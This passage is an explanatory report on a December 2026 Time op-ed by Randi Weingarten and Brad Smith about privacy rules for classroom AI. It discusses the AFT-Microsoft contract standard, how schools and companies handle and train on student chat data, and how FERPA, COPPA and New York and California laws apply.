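# Randi Weingarten and Brad Smith's December 2026 Time op-ed on privacy rules for classroom AI

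## Who wrote the op-ed, and what led up to it?

On December 3, 2026, Time published *AI Is in the Classroom. Privacy Rules Should Be Too*, an op-ed by Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), and Brad Smith, the vice chair and president of Microsoft. They argue that the United States can lead both in developing artificial intelligence and in protecting students, but that time to do so is running out.

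Three months before the op-ed, Weingarten and Smith signed a 31-page contract, the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) (the Standard). It sets privacy and safety terms for AI products that companies sell to schools, and any US school district that buys such products from Microsoft can ask for the same terms in its own contract. Weingarten and Smith were therefore already partners when they wrote the op-ed, and the Standard was a concrete example of the rules they had in mind.

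### The union and the company

Weingarten represents the 1.8 million members of the AFT, the country's second-largest teachers' union. Besides teachers from pre-kindergarten to twelfth grade, its members include many people who do not teach in schools, such as university faculty, nurses, government employees and school support staff. The AFT affiliate most involved in these events is New York City's United Federation of Teachers (UFT), which has 200,000 members. Its president, Michael Mulgrew, announced the Standard with Weingarten and Smith, but only those two signed it.

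Microsoft's contract is formally with the National Academy for AI Instruction, which Microsoft helps to fund, rather than with either union. The AFT and the UFT founded the Academy, a teacher-training body in New York, in July 2025 with Microsoft, OpenAI (the developer of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models). Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions, gives the Academy's target as 400,000 educators in five years, roughly a tenth of the US teaching workforce, in *Union-powered National Academy for AI Instruction* (2025). Weingarten signed the Standard on the Academy's behalf, using her AFT title.

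Smith's company, Microsoft, sells schools software that now includes AI. Its main offering is Microsoft 365 Education, the school edition of its office programs. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that the subscription would include Copilot Notebooks, a study tool built on its AI assistant Copilot, at no extra cost. The announcement also covered Learning Zone, which lets a teacher set the pace of a live lesson and see what students are doing in real time. A division called Microsoft Elevate, led by Justin Spelhaug, oversees the company's work with schools.

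Google, however, is the market leader, according to Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into Its AI for Schools*, an article for the education news site EdSurge that appeared the day before the op-ed. When the op-ed came out, Microsoft, where Smith was president, had already accepted a set of privacy rules, while Google was in open dispute with officials in New York, Los Angeles and elsewhere over the AI features in its education software.

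### What one pupil's chat leaves behind

Most of the argument over AI in schools is about what happens to the words children type. Suppose a twelve-year-old logs in to a classroom AI tool with her school account and asks for help with the opening of an essay about her grandmother's cancer. The tool suggests two ways to begin, and she picks one.

A student's use of the tool produces more data than the essay does, including her question (the "prompt"), the tool's answer, her account name, the device she used, the time and perhaps her location. All of this is student data under the Standard, which defines the term as any information directly related to an identifiable student, regardless of how sensitive it is. Grades, disciplinary records and patterns of behavior count too. In doubtful cases, the company has to treat the information as student data.

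That breadth suits chatbots because pupils can type anything into them, whereas a school knows in advance what will go into an online gradebook. A company's computers now hold information about this pupil's family's health that nobody at the school asked for and that may never have been in a school record. Axios' *AI in education's potential privacy nightmare* (2025) made much the same point a year before the Standard, warning that chatbots can expose large amounts of personal data in ways that few parents, students or teachers fully understand.

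In the contract, "covered data" means student data plus anything that teachers, administrators or the district put into the tool or get out of it. "Telemetry" means technical information about how the product is running, such as response times or crashes, after the company has removed anything that could reasonably identify a student or teacher. Telemetry is not covered data. The company may use it to keep the service working and improve the product, but not to train a generative model (the kind of AI that writes text or makes images) or build a profile of anyone.

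A company can then store the chat. Some services keep nothing after the session ends, which is called "zero data retention", while others keep chats for a period the customer chooses. A stored chat can leak, but if the pupil had written something that suggested she was in danger, an adult might need to see it the next day, so zero retention is not automatically the safest choice for a school. The Standard makes the Academy responsible for its own records when a provider keeps none, and a district in that position would have the same problem.

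The tool may also remember her, which means the company saves details from one session for use in the next, such as that she is twelve, that she struggles with openings, or that her grandmother is ill. The Standard calls these notes "memory files". In a typical design, the software adds the saved notes to the pupil's next question, and the AI model reads both together. The model itself stays the same, and if someone erases the notes, the next conversation starts from nothing. Memory would let a tutoring program pick up where it left off last week, and it also builds up a profile of a child over a school year.

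Training goes further, because it changes the model. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine the text it produces. To train it, engineers run examples through it and adjust the weights until the output fits the examples better. Answering the pupil's question leaves the weights unchanged. But if the company later trained the model on her chat, deleting the stored copy would not reverse the adjustment, and models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. When Axios asked privacy advocates and AI companies about classroom AI, the use of student work for training came first on the resulting list of worries. The Standard forbids this use, apart from a narrow exception for safety and security, and defines training to include any use of data to alter a model's behavior, whether or not the weights change.

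The pupil in this example was using the tool herself, which makes it student-facing AI. Other products are for teachers, such as Anthropic's Claude for Teachers. Anthropic accepted the union's terms for that product in November, as Sparks (2026) reported for Education Week in *Anthropic Agrees to Protections for Teachers Who Use Claude*. The distinction matters a great deal to parents and school boards, who mostly want to restrict what children use, but it matters less for privacy. A teacher who pastes the essay into a grading assistant passes on the same facts about the grandmother, and the pupil may never know. A school that bans every student-facing tool will still have student data in AI systems if its teachers use them.

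The line sometimes falls within a single product. Administrators can restrict students in Copilot Chat, Microsoft's general AI chat program, to a mode called Study and Learn, which encourages them to work through a problem before they get an answer. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Highlights AI Safety in New Guide for Schools* (2026), that setting also blocks the general-purpose Copilot features. The district's IT staff can therefore give students a much narrower tutor in the same program that teachers use as an open-ended assistant.

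Privacy lawyers distinguish between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on a customer's instructions. The controller has more of the legal responsibility. Microsoft describes itself in an addendum to the Standard as a processor for the customers of its online services. By that description, the twelve-year-old's school district is the controller of her chat data, and Microsoft handles it on the district's instructions.

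Under this label, if the law requires a parent's consent because she is under 13, the district has to get it or else decide which products to turn off. If her mother wants to know what the tool holds about her daughter, the district has to find out, with reasonable help from Microsoft. A company that was a controller would have both duties itself.

"Instructions" also has a looser meaning here than in ordinary speech. Microsoft says they include the company's own product terms, the settings a district has chosen, and the actions of people using the software. A district that has never opened the settings page has presumably still instructed Microsoft to use the defaults. Much of a child's protection under this arrangement depends on whether her district has staff with time to check the settings.

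### From the Academy to the op-ed

The events that led to the op-ed took about seventeen months, and most of them fell in the last three.

- July 2025: the AFT and the UFT launch the Academy with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.
- May 27, 2026: Weingarten gives a speech, "Devices Down, Eyes Up, Hands-On", calling for strict limits on screens and AI for younger children.
- Early September 2026: New York City announces a one-year moratorium on student-facing AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles follows with restrictions for students of all ages.
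- September 7, 2026: Weingarten and Smith sign the Standard.
- September 9, 2026: Weingarten, Smith and Mulgrew announce it.
- November 1, 2026: US districts can begin adding its terms to their existing Microsoft agreements.
- November 10, 2026: the AFT and the UFT announce that Anthropic has signed.
- December 1, 2026: Weingarten calls for a pause on the development of the most dangerous frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems.
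- December 2, 2026: Microsoft publishes a guide for families and educators, "Understanding AI for Schools".
- December 3, 2026: Time publishes the op-ed.

The two city school systems' bans probably account for the timing and tone of the September announcement better than they account for the terms Microsoft agreed to. Keierleber observes that the Standard seems to directly address the concerns of skeptical parents and administrators, and the union's press release presented the agreement as building on New York's ban. But nobody drafts and negotiates 31 pages of contract in a week. The AFT described months of intense negotiations. A union has reasons to stress how hard it bargained, but a statement from Anthropic lends the account some support. Education Week (2026) carried the statement in September, two months before Anthropic signed anything, and in it the company said that it too had been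 working with the AFT on a standard for safety and privacy.

Under the Standard, a district with an existing Microsoft contract has to ask for the new terms. Education Week reported that the terms would apply to existing contracts as of November 1, which could be misread to mean that the change is automatic.

The Standard gives each company that signs it 90 days to produce a plain-language guide to its educational AI products, with answers to common questions about privacy and safety. Counting from September 7, Microsoft's deadline was December 6. The company published its guide on December 2, and the op-ed came out the next morning. THE Journal described the guide as an effort to reassure parents and educators.

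Weingarten's statement of December 1 fits less easily with the op-ed, which she published two days later with the president of one of the world's largest technology companies. In *We Must Keep Humans in Control* (2026), she demanded an immediate halt to the development and deployment of frontier systems that pose potentially catastrophic risks, until there are enforceable and independently verified safeguards. She wrote that voluntary corporate assurances are not enough. But she also wrote that she was not proposing to walk away from technology companies that accept "real, binding safeguards", and gave the Standard as the example.

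Both signatories had also said that a contract was second best to a law. Modan (2026) reports in *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* that Weingarten hoped to see the safeguards "embedded in law" one day. Spelhaug, for Microsoft, told Keierleber that companies needed to build such standards with unions and school systems "until those rules are on the books". By December their agreement bound two AI companies and could protect a pupil only if her district bought from one of them and asked for the terms.

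## What does the op-ed argue, and does the argument hold?

According to the op-ed's headline, AI is already in the classroom, so privacy rules should be there too. In the summary line below it, Weingarten and Smith write that "we can both lead in developing AI and lead in protecting students", and add that the window of opportunity is closing. The account below relies on those two lines and takes its reasons and proposals from statements Weingarten or Smith made elsewhere, so the op-ed may put them differently.

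The standfirst contains two claims to test: that leading in AI and protecting students are compatible, and that little time is left. "We" there presumably refers to the United States, since a teachers' union does not develop AI.

### Who is supposed to make the rules

The headline leaves open who should write the privacy rules, and the two authors have not always given the same answer.

Weingarten wants legislation. She says the federal laws on health and education records "never envisioned the advent of AI". At the September announcement, she said the union would "keep fighting" for federal and state standards (Sparks, 2026, *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*). She called the agreement with Microsoft "a very important first step" (Gioino, 2026, *Microsoft’s move in the AI school debate*). Eleven days later she published a column, *AI safety must be the priority*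 (AFT, 2026), with a summary line urging officials to act now to make safety "as important as innovation".

Smith has sounded less keen on laws. In February 2026 he told the India AI Impact Summit that AI companies do not need laws to do the right thing in areas such as child safety (Hersey, 2026, *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do*). By September he was saying that the agreement with the union had to "have teeth", including audits and legal enforcement. These positions are consistent if those measures are contractual, because a contract can bind Microsoft without Congress passing a law. According to Keierleber, the company describes the Standard as a stopgap until there are laws, which is closer to Weingarten's position.

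Someone who agreed with the headline could therefore support a federal law, or just more contracts like Microsoft's. In its *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft* (2026), Fairplay, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online, credited the unions with important standards but hoped the deal would not "hoodwink policymakers" into thinking they had no need to restrict AI in schools by law.

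Weingarten explained why she went to a company in remarks transcribed in Grabien's *Randi Weingarten Details Agreement with Microsoft*. Parents and teachers needed to know that their data would be safe, she said, and that takes the cooperation of the technology providers "because they do the infrastructure". She is right that only the company can switch off training or delete a chat from its own computers, but a law can order it to do both whether or not it agrees. Her point is a good reason to negotiate while there is no law, but a weaker reason to prefer negotiation to legislation.

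A school district has to ask for the Standard's terms, and Weingarten wants other AI companies to accept them.

### The argument from trust

Smith's case for compatibility depends on trust. Schools will not use a product that parents and teachers do not trust, and its maker cannot lead in a market that excludes it. Binding rules give people a reason to trust the product, which helps it spread. At the September announcement, Smith defended the audits and enforcement terms as necessary so that "people can have confidence in the technology that their kids may use". Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* likewise calls trust "essential to unlocking AI’s benefits". Microsoft's Spelhaug told Keierleber that AI was moving faster than the trust the company needed to build.

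Smith seems to regard resistance to AI partly as a matter of customer preference. In a June essay for that year's graduates, he compared rejecting AI to preferring natural fibres over synthetic ones. The Next Web (2026) objected that this made the backlash a question of taste and left out the jobs that AI was displacing. The comparison fits the trust argument well, because a company that thinks its customers lack confidence will look for ways to reassure them.

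The first step of the argument looks sound. New York and Los Angeles did shut student-facing AI out of many classrooms, and privacy was among their concerns. The evidence that rules bring schools back is much weaker. By December 2, a month after the Standard's terms became available, about two dozen of the country's roughly 13,000 districts had expressed interest in adding them. School boards are slow and a month is not long, but two dozen inquiries do not show that contract terms restore confidence. Even Mulgrew, who announced the Standard alongside Smith, told Sparks that he still supported New York's ban. He wants trained teachers to review the products before anyone considers lifting it.

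Josh Golin, Fairplay's executive director, said in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students* (2026), that schools might take good privacy terms as a sign that they should use the tool. If so, the trust created by the rules would increase adoption, as Smith expects, without anyone having checked whether students learn more. The op-ed's headline is about privacy, but its standfirst is about "protecting students", which is broader. Evidence that privacy and commercial success go together would support only the narrower claim about privacy.

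Microsoft's own signature is also weak evidence of how much the terms would burden other companies. In its fact sheet on the National Academy for AI Instruction's Standard, the company writes that the commitments "reflect principles Microsoft has long championed". If that is true, Microsoft gave up little by promising not to train on student data or sell it. It did take on some new burdens, such as liability to districts and the cost of an independent study of how fair and accessible its products are. But a company that relied on pupils' chats to improve its models, or on advertising to pay for them, would lose far more by signing.

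Weingarten also accepts that protection can involve trade-offs. Two days before the op-ed, she demanded a halt to frontier systems, which would deliberately slow American AI companies. Coming from her, the claim that the country can lead in both AI and protection makes most sense as a claim about classrooms.

### Does privacy law slow innovation?

The standard objection to the op-ed's first claim is that privacy rules make new products more expensive to build, so fewer people build them. Much of the evidence comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It requires organizations to have a legal basis for using personal data, gives people the right to see their data and have it erased, and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

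Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the app market, they estimated that in the long run the GDPR reduces both app use and the benefit people get from apps by about a third.

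The loss can be this large even though most apps have hardly any users, because developers cannot tell in advance which apps will be popular. If half as many developers try, the store loses some future hits along with the failures. However, the estimate leaves out whatever people gained in privacy. It also relies on comparing the store before and after the law, so it is hard to rule out the effects of other changes in the app business at the time.

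Demirer and colleagues (2024) had a better comparison group in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*. They used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare changes in data use among European firms and similar American firms. After the GDPR, the European firms stored 26% less data and processed 15% less than expected from the American trend. They estimated that the law had the same effect as a 20% rise in the cost of data. This is firmer evidence that the law caused the change, but less clearly evidence of harm. One purpose of the law was to get companies to keep less personal data, so a 26% drop could count as success.

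Both studies show that privacy rules can have drawbacks, which contradicts the standfirst if it means that there is no trade-off at all. Their findings apply only partly to school AI.

The GDPR applied to almost every business that handled Europeans' data, including app developers who relied on advertising income. Schools usually buy AI through licences, with a public body as the customer. A ban on selling pupils' data or using it for advertising therefore reduces income less for a product that a district pays for than for an app funded by advertising. The Standard is also a contract, so a start-up that has not signed it can carry on as before unless its customers begin to insist on the terms.

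School purchasing was already slow and expensive before AI. Hurkadli and Stewart report in *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag*, a Brookings Institution article, that the average district has nearly 3,000 education technology tools and that vetting them is costly. A shared set of terms could reduce that work. A company that had met the terms once could offer them to every district, and a district's lawyer would not have to read a new privacy policy for each product. This might help small companies, provided that enough districts accepted the same text.

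The app study points to what could go wrong if districts made the Standard a condition of every sale. Certifications, independent security tests and audits cost a small company a much larger share of its income than they cost Microsoft, so some start-ups would probably leave the school market or never enter it. American leadership in frontier AI would hardly suffer, because the companies at the frontier can afford the audits. But schools would have fewer classroom tools to choose from, and large vendors would face less competition.

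The Standard has another drawback, which neither GDPR study measured. A company that wants to build a good fractions tutor would like to train it on thousands of records of children getting fractions wrong, but the Standard stops it from doing so. Companies could still pay volunteers or run studies with parents' consent, but they would collect less data and pay more for it. Losing pupils' chats probably matters little for general-purpose models, which are trained on enormous amounts of other text.

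On this evidence, the compatibility claim holds up fairly well for large AI companies and for the kind of privacy terms Microsoft signed, but it is weaker for small education companies.

### Why the window might be closing

The standfirst gives a deadline without a reason. Weingarten has offered two possible reasons elsewhere.

One concern is that schools adopt technology before anyone has set limits on it. In July 2025, Weingarten told Education Week that privacy was going to be "a very urgent priority". Weingarten (2026) describes the problem at greater length in *Tapping the Brakes on Devices*, an essay for the journal Democracy. When she began teaching in the 1990s, she writes, school computers were "glorified typewriters" with no internet connection. Schools began handing out laptops in the 2010s, the pandemic sped this up, and many school systems now give a device to every student,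 including some five-year-olds.

Conservatives who agree with Weingarten on little else make a similar argument. The Heritage Foundation's *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2026) argues that safeguards "often arrive too late" when powerful technologies are introduced without clear limits. Its main example is Google, which won wide adoption by offering schools discounted Chromebook laptops and free classroom apps.

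Google's recent dispute with school districts suggests that that kind of dependence weakens a customer's bargaining position. Keierleber reports that Google said it would cut off Search for any district that turned down its AI features, and that 39 Democrats in Washington asked federal regulators to investigate. A district that uses Google software throughout its schools cannot easily refuse such terms.

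Even so, schools can reverse course, as New York and Los Angeles did. Los Angeles also disabled the AI summaries in Google search on school devices. Buying a technology also doesn't mean that teachers will come to rely on it. Manhattan Institute's *One Size Does Not Fit All* describes the same pattern of products arriving before the evidence, but it also cites a 1999 study of Silicon Valley schools, among the best equipped in the country, where fewer than 10% of teachers used computers for instruction at least once a week. Changing course probably gets more expensive every year, which is a reason to act soon, but schools could still do it later.

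Weingarten's other reason is political. In an email to union members archived by Political Emails, she wrote of "a new urgency" about training teachers in AI, which she blamed on the Trump administration's hostility to public education. As an example, she cited a budget law whose backers had tried to use it to block all AI regulation for a decade. The attempt failed, but who may regulate AI is still unsettled. *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that House Republicans introduced two data privacy bills that month to create a single federal standard. A strong national law would give Weingarten much of what she has asked for, but a weak one that overrode stricter state laws would end the states' chance to set stronger rules.

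Two further reasons can be inferred from the situation, though neither author gives them in the statements described here. The first concerns the bans in New York and Los Angeles, which are set to last a year while the districts plan to audit their technology contracts and AI tools for privacy, transparency and accountability. Rules in force before those audits end could influence what the districts do next. For Microsoft, the window may therefore be the time left to win schools back before the temporary bans become lasting policy.

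Weingarten is unlikely to want quite the same thing as Smith. She has called for a ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools, and her union is moving toward more limits. *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans* (Sparks, 2026) reported that the union had wanted a "seat at the table" with AI companies in the summer of 2025. Less than a year later, it was trying to keep much student use of AI out of classrooms. Weingarten and Smith can agree that time is short even though he worries that schools will keep AI out and she worries that they will let it in without limits.

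A pause need not hurt schools much in the long run, either. In *3 reasons why ‘going slow to go fast’ is the right approach*, another Brookings article, the education scholar Rebecca Winthrop uses evidence from the field to argue for adopting AI slowly at first. A district that followed her advice could demand privacy terms now and put off the decision about using the products.

The other inferred reason, and the strongest one for acting quickly, is that AI models may be trained on pupils' data. A district can renegotiate a bad contract or replace a bad product, but deleting a pupil's chat does not undo training on it. A rule that comes a year late therefore cannot fully protect what children typed during that year. The urgency depends on whether companies are training on such data now. If Microsoft has followed the principles it says it has long championed, its school products do not pose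 the greatest risk.

More of it probably lies in accounts that no school has bought. By March 2026, more than half of American teenagers had used an AI chatbot to find information and do schoolwork, according to AFT's *People Power and Advancing Rights, Justice, and Democracy in the AI Age*. When a teenager does homework on a personal account, the district has no contract with the company for that account, so adding the Standard to the district's Microsoft agreement would not change what happens to the chat.

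## What do US laws already require when AI handles student data?

Weingarten's remark that "HIPAA and FERPA never envisioned the advent of AI" is historically accurate. Congress passed FERPA, the main federal law on student records, in 1974, and HIPAA, the health privacy law, in 1996. But agencies and courts routinely apply old laws to new technology, so a statute's age doesn't settle whether it covers a chatbot. The AFT's September press release claimed more broadly that schools lacked "any meaningful federal and state rules governing artificial intelligence". That is harder to defend, at least for privacy, because several laws that don't mention AI already restrict what a company can do with a student's words.

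HIPAA matters little here because it applies to hospitals, doctors, insurers and the companies that work for them, and it excludes student records covered by FERPA. It would apply if a hospital leaked the grandmother's diagnosis, but it almost certainly doesn't apply when her granddaughter types that diagnosis into a school's AI tutor.

### Is a pupil's chat an education record?

FERPA applies to schools that receive money from the US Department of Education, which in practice means every public school district. It gives parents the right to see their children's education records and bars schools from releasing personal information from those records without a parent's written consent, unless a listed exception applies. The regulations in the U.S. Department of Education's *FERPA* define an education record as one that is directly related to a student and kept by a school or someone acting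 for it.

A chat about a twelve-year-old's family, under her own account, is directly related to her. It is less clear whether the chat is "maintained", as FERPA requires of an education record. The Congressional Research Service (2026), in *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)*, describes a relevant Supreme Court case, *Owasso v. Falvo* (2002), in which parents objected to pupils grading one another's papers and calling out the marks. The Court held that such grades were not education records before the teacher wrote them down, because the word "maintain" suggested records kept in a filing cabinet in a records room or in a permanent secure database. A chat that a company stores for the district closely resembles an entry in such a database, but one that disappears when the session ends is more like a quiz being graded by a classmate and may fall outside FERPA.

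The U.S. Department of Education's *Protecting Student Privacy While Using Online Educational Services* (2014) says that information from a student's use of an online service might come under FERPA, the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment (PPRA), both, or neither. The PPRA is a companion law on surveys of students and on marketing that uses their information.

The tool's notes about the pupil are an easier case. Suppose it has recorded that she struggles with openings and inferred that she is anxious about illness. If the company keeps that profile for the school, it fits the definition of an education record as well as a report card does. FERPA exempts a teacher's private notes, but only if the teacher alone holds them and nobody except a substitute can see them, and a file on a company's server probably would not meet that condition. The girl's mother could therefore ask to see the profile,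 and the school would have 45 days to show it to her. If she thought it was misleading, she could ask the school to correct it, and if the school refused, it would have to offer her a hearing.

A recent dispute on another subject supports this reading. Some schools had kept students' "gender plans" in separate files and argued that these were not part of the official record. The Education Department rejected that distinction in a March 2025 letter to schools, saying that, with certain exceptions, anything a school maintains about a student is an education record. An AI profile kept apart from the gradebook would be hard to exclude on that reasoning.

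No one seems to have tested these rules on a chatbot. Parents cannot sue under FERPA, so courts do not routinely interpret it in cases against schools, as the Congressional Research Service points out. In June 2026, the Service based its account of the rules for online services on Education Department guidance from 2014 and 2020, and said of AI only that the tools "may raise novel issues". This is the best support for Weingarten's claim. FERPA probably covers most of what worries her, but a school's lawyer has to argue that by analogy to paper records.

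### How a company gets the data without asking parents

Schools don't collect a signed form from every family before a class uses new software. They rely on FERPA's "school official" exception, which lets staff with an educational reason see a student's records and which the regulations extend to outside companies. U.S. Department of Education's *Who is a "school official" under FERPA?* lists four conditions. The company must:

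- do a job for which the school would otherwise use its own employees;
- be under the school's direct control in how it uses and keeps the records;
- use the records only for the purpose for which the school shared them, and not pass them on without authority;
- meet the criteria for a school official in the school's annual notice to parents.

According to the 2014 guidance, a school can usually establish "direct control" over a company by signing a contract, and in some cases the company's own terms of service are enough. The regulations do not require a written agreement for this exception. A district could therefore meet the requirement by accepting terms the company wrote, as long as they contain the right limits. The district must also be able to get a child's records from the company when a parent asks for them.

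The limit on how a company may use the records is stricter. A company that receives records this way cannot sell them or use them to target advertisements at students. In the department's example, a firm that runs cafeteria accounts may not use a child's lunch purchases to advertise food to that child. The AFT tells parents that Microsoft has promised not to sell or repurpose student data, but part of that promise restates a rule that districts and their contractors already had to follow.

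The rules are less clear on training AI models. If a district shares records so that a company can run a tutor, the company would go beyond that purpose by using them to build an unrelated product. But the 2014 guidance lets a provider of school email and similar programs use data, "even in individually identifiable form", to improve how it delivers them, for example by filtering spam. Spam filters are usually models trained on people's mail, so a company could say that training its tutor on pupils' chats improves the tutor in the same way. The obvious reply is that the next version of a general-purpose language model will serve millions of people outside the district, and the district didn't share the records for that purpose.

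Companies have more freedom with de-identified data. Once a company has removed identifying details and reasonably concluded that nobody could work out who the student is, FERPA no longer restricts how it uses the remaining data. The 2014 guidance describes a tutoring company that removes identifying details from its records of keystrokes and success rates, then uses the records to develop new products. This is lawful unless the district's contract forbids it.

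De-identification works well enough for keystrokes but badly for essays. The regulations count family members' names as identifying information, along with anything that would let a reasonable person in the school community recognize the child. Deleting the pupil's name from the chat about her grandmother would not be enough if her classmates know whose grandmother has cancer. Applying this definition strictly to millions of conversations would be very hard, and a company that applied it loosely would probably never be challenged.

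The PPRA requires districts to notify parents, and let them opt out, when information collected from students will be used for marketing. But it exempts information used exclusively to develop, evaluate or provide educational products for students or schools. That exemption easily covers building a better AI tutor for schools.

### A penalty too large to use

A parent who thinks a school has broken FERPA can complain to the Education Department within 180 days. If the department agrees, it tells the school what to change and gives it time to do so. A school risks a sanction only if it still refuses, and the main sanction is losing federal education money. Taking that money away would hurt the pupils whose privacy the law protects, so the department has had good reason to settle for a promise to comply. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that, as of 2025, the department had never imposed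 a financial penalty on an institution for violating FERPA.

Under FERPA, the company faces no fine. If it improperly shares student information, the district that supplied it must deny the company access to its student records for at least five years. For a national supplier, that could mean losing one customer. Education Week (2018) reported that no company had ever received such a ban, and quoted Amelia Vance, a privacy lawyer then at the Future of Privacy Forum, on the "massive assumption that FERPA is toothless".

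The ban is also poorly suited to AI training. The regulations impose it for passing information on, and a company that trains its own model on students' chats may never pass them to anyone. The department might therefore have no direct penalty against a company even when it clearly misuses student data for training.

Parents cannot sue to enforce FERPA when the department does not act, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that the law gives individuals no enforceable right. A 2025 House bill, the Parental Rights Relief Act, would create one and let judges order schools to comply. The Congressional Research Service warns that the bill might help less than it seems to, because federal courts require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury. A family might struggle to show one if their child's essay went into a training set but was not leaked and they lost no money.

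Enforcement picked up in 2026, though for other reasons. Under the U.S. Department of Education's *Department of Education and Department of Justice Student Privacy Protection Partnership*, Justice Department lawyers now review and investigate complaints, while the Education Department keeps the final decision. Walsh (2026) reports in *Trump Admin. Turns to Student Privacy Laws in Gender Identity Fights* that federal officials increasingly cite these laws in disputes with school districts over gender identity. The Education Department found California's education agency in violation in January and four Kansas districts in April. Olney (2026) reports in *KCK schools fire back after Justice, Education Depts. allege violations of law* that by July it had announced enforcement measures against one district, which disputed the allegations. In October the two departments wrote to state attorneys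 general about "patterns of noncompliance", according to *Trump administration threatens federal funds over mental health screenings* (Modan, 2026).

These cases suggest that the federal government can enforce FERPA. Federal officials have pursued schools that they accuse of hiding information from parents, and have focused far less on what companies do with student data. A district whose AI tutor builds profiles that parents don't know about might face more risk from this campaign than a company that trains its AI on students' chats.

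### Children under 13

COPPA, the children's online privacy law, binds companies directly, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can seek fines for violations. The law covers commercial online services directed to children under 13, as well as those whose operators know they are collecting data from a child under 13. Operators generally must get a parent's consent before collecting the data.

The FTC used the law against trained algorithms before ChatGPT existed. In a 2022 settlement, it made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy any algorithms it had built from data that its weight-loss app collected unlawfully from children. Deleting a pupil's chat does not undo training on it, but a regulator can order the company to delete the model as well. This is much easier to do to a weight-loss app than to a frontier model with hundreds of millions of users.

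The Federal Trade Commission's updated *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) took effect on June 23, 2025 and gave companies until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of it. Companies now need a parent's separate consent before they disclose a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The commission explained that disclosing data to train AI is not integral. Weingarten named two federal laws that did not anticipate AI but did not mention this rule, which regulators had just revised with AI in mind. The rule also forbids companies to keep children's data indefinitely, although it sets no maximum period, as the education news site K-12 Dive noted.

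COPPA's separate consent requirement applies when a company shares data with a third party. A company that uses student data to train its own model falls under COPPA's more general requirements. In a classroom, how those apply depends on whether a school can consent in place of a parent.

The FTC has long said in guidance that schools can consent to data collection on parents' behalf under COPPA, provided that the company uses the data only for education. In 2024 it proposed to write this into the regulations. The proposal would have let companies use the data to develop and improve the specific service that the school had authorized, which would have partly clarified when they could train AI on it. The FTC dropped the provision from the final rule because the Education Department had said in fall 2024 that it intended to amend its FERPA regulations, and the FTC did not want the two sets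 of rules to conflict. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025), the commission indicated that it would keep enforcing COPPA in schools under its existing guidance.

School consent therefore rests on guidance, which an agency can withdraw much more easily than a regulation. In *Webinar on New COPPA Rule and PIPC's Initial Thoughts*, the Public Interest Privacy Center, a nonprofit, called the FTC's reason for the omission "a flimsy excuse" and said it left schools and parents in continued uncertainty. The center also argued that asking every parent instead would leave families to judge complicated data risks for themselves. That seems right. A parent who gets a consent form for each of a classroom's apps will sign most of them, and a teacher with two refusals in a class of 25 has to plan a second version of each lesson that uses the app.

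The FTC pursues companies that shift their legal responsibilities onto schools. In 2023 it brought a case against Edmodo, a classroom platform, for using children's data for advertising and leaving schools to handle parental consent.

COPPA is also limited by age. Its consent requirement ends when a child turns 13, which is about when pupils begin to use chatbots heavily for homework. Fortune's (2026) coverage of the Standard cited COPPA as evidence of a broader gap in federal law than the one Weingarten had described.

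### What New York and California add

Most states have student privacy laws. The AFT's reference to missing state rules seems odd because one of these laws covers New York City, where the AFT announced the Standard. New York's Education Law 2-d, passed in 2014, bars schools and their contractors from selling students' personally identifiable information or using it for marketing or other commercial purposes. The state's regulations define those purposes to include using student data "to develop, improve or market products or services to students".

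Read plainly, that covers AI training. A company that trains its tutor on New York pupils' identifiable chats in order to sell a better tutor is using student data to improve a product for students. The company could argue that a general-purpose model is not a product for students, or that fixing faults in the tutor is part of the service the district bought. As with FERPA, it is also unclear whether New York's law covers chats, since it protects information "from student records". But it is much closer to a ban on training than anything in federal law.

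New York also requires each district to publish what a contractor will use the data for and what will happen to it when the contract ends. State officials can fine contractors and bar them from student data for up to five years. Parents cannot sue their school district under this law or FERPA.

California's Student Online Personal Information Protection Act, also passed in 2014, applies to the company even if it has no agreement with a school. It protects material that a student creates or provides while using an educational service, so it covers the chat regardless of who "maintains" it. Companies may not sell the information, use it for targeted advertising, or profile a student except for school purposes. The company may use the tutor's notes on the twelve-year-old to guide her lessons, but not to work out what she might buy.

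On training, though, California is more permissive than New York. The act lets a company use student information for "maintaining, developing, supporting, improving, or diagnosing" its own service, which does not appear to forbid training an AI tutor on its users' chats. The act also exempts general-audience services, so it covers a small company that sells only to schools but not a chatbot built for the general public, even if half a class uses it.

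A separate California law on school contracts makes up for some of this. It bars a company from using pupil records, including information obtained directly from a pupil through software a teacher assigned, for any purpose its contract does not require or specifically permit. A company can still train on the chats if its contract with the district allows it, so the Standard's flat ban on training would strengthen protection in California. New York law probably already prohibits this training, so the ban would mostly add certainty there.

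### Who gets to write the next rules

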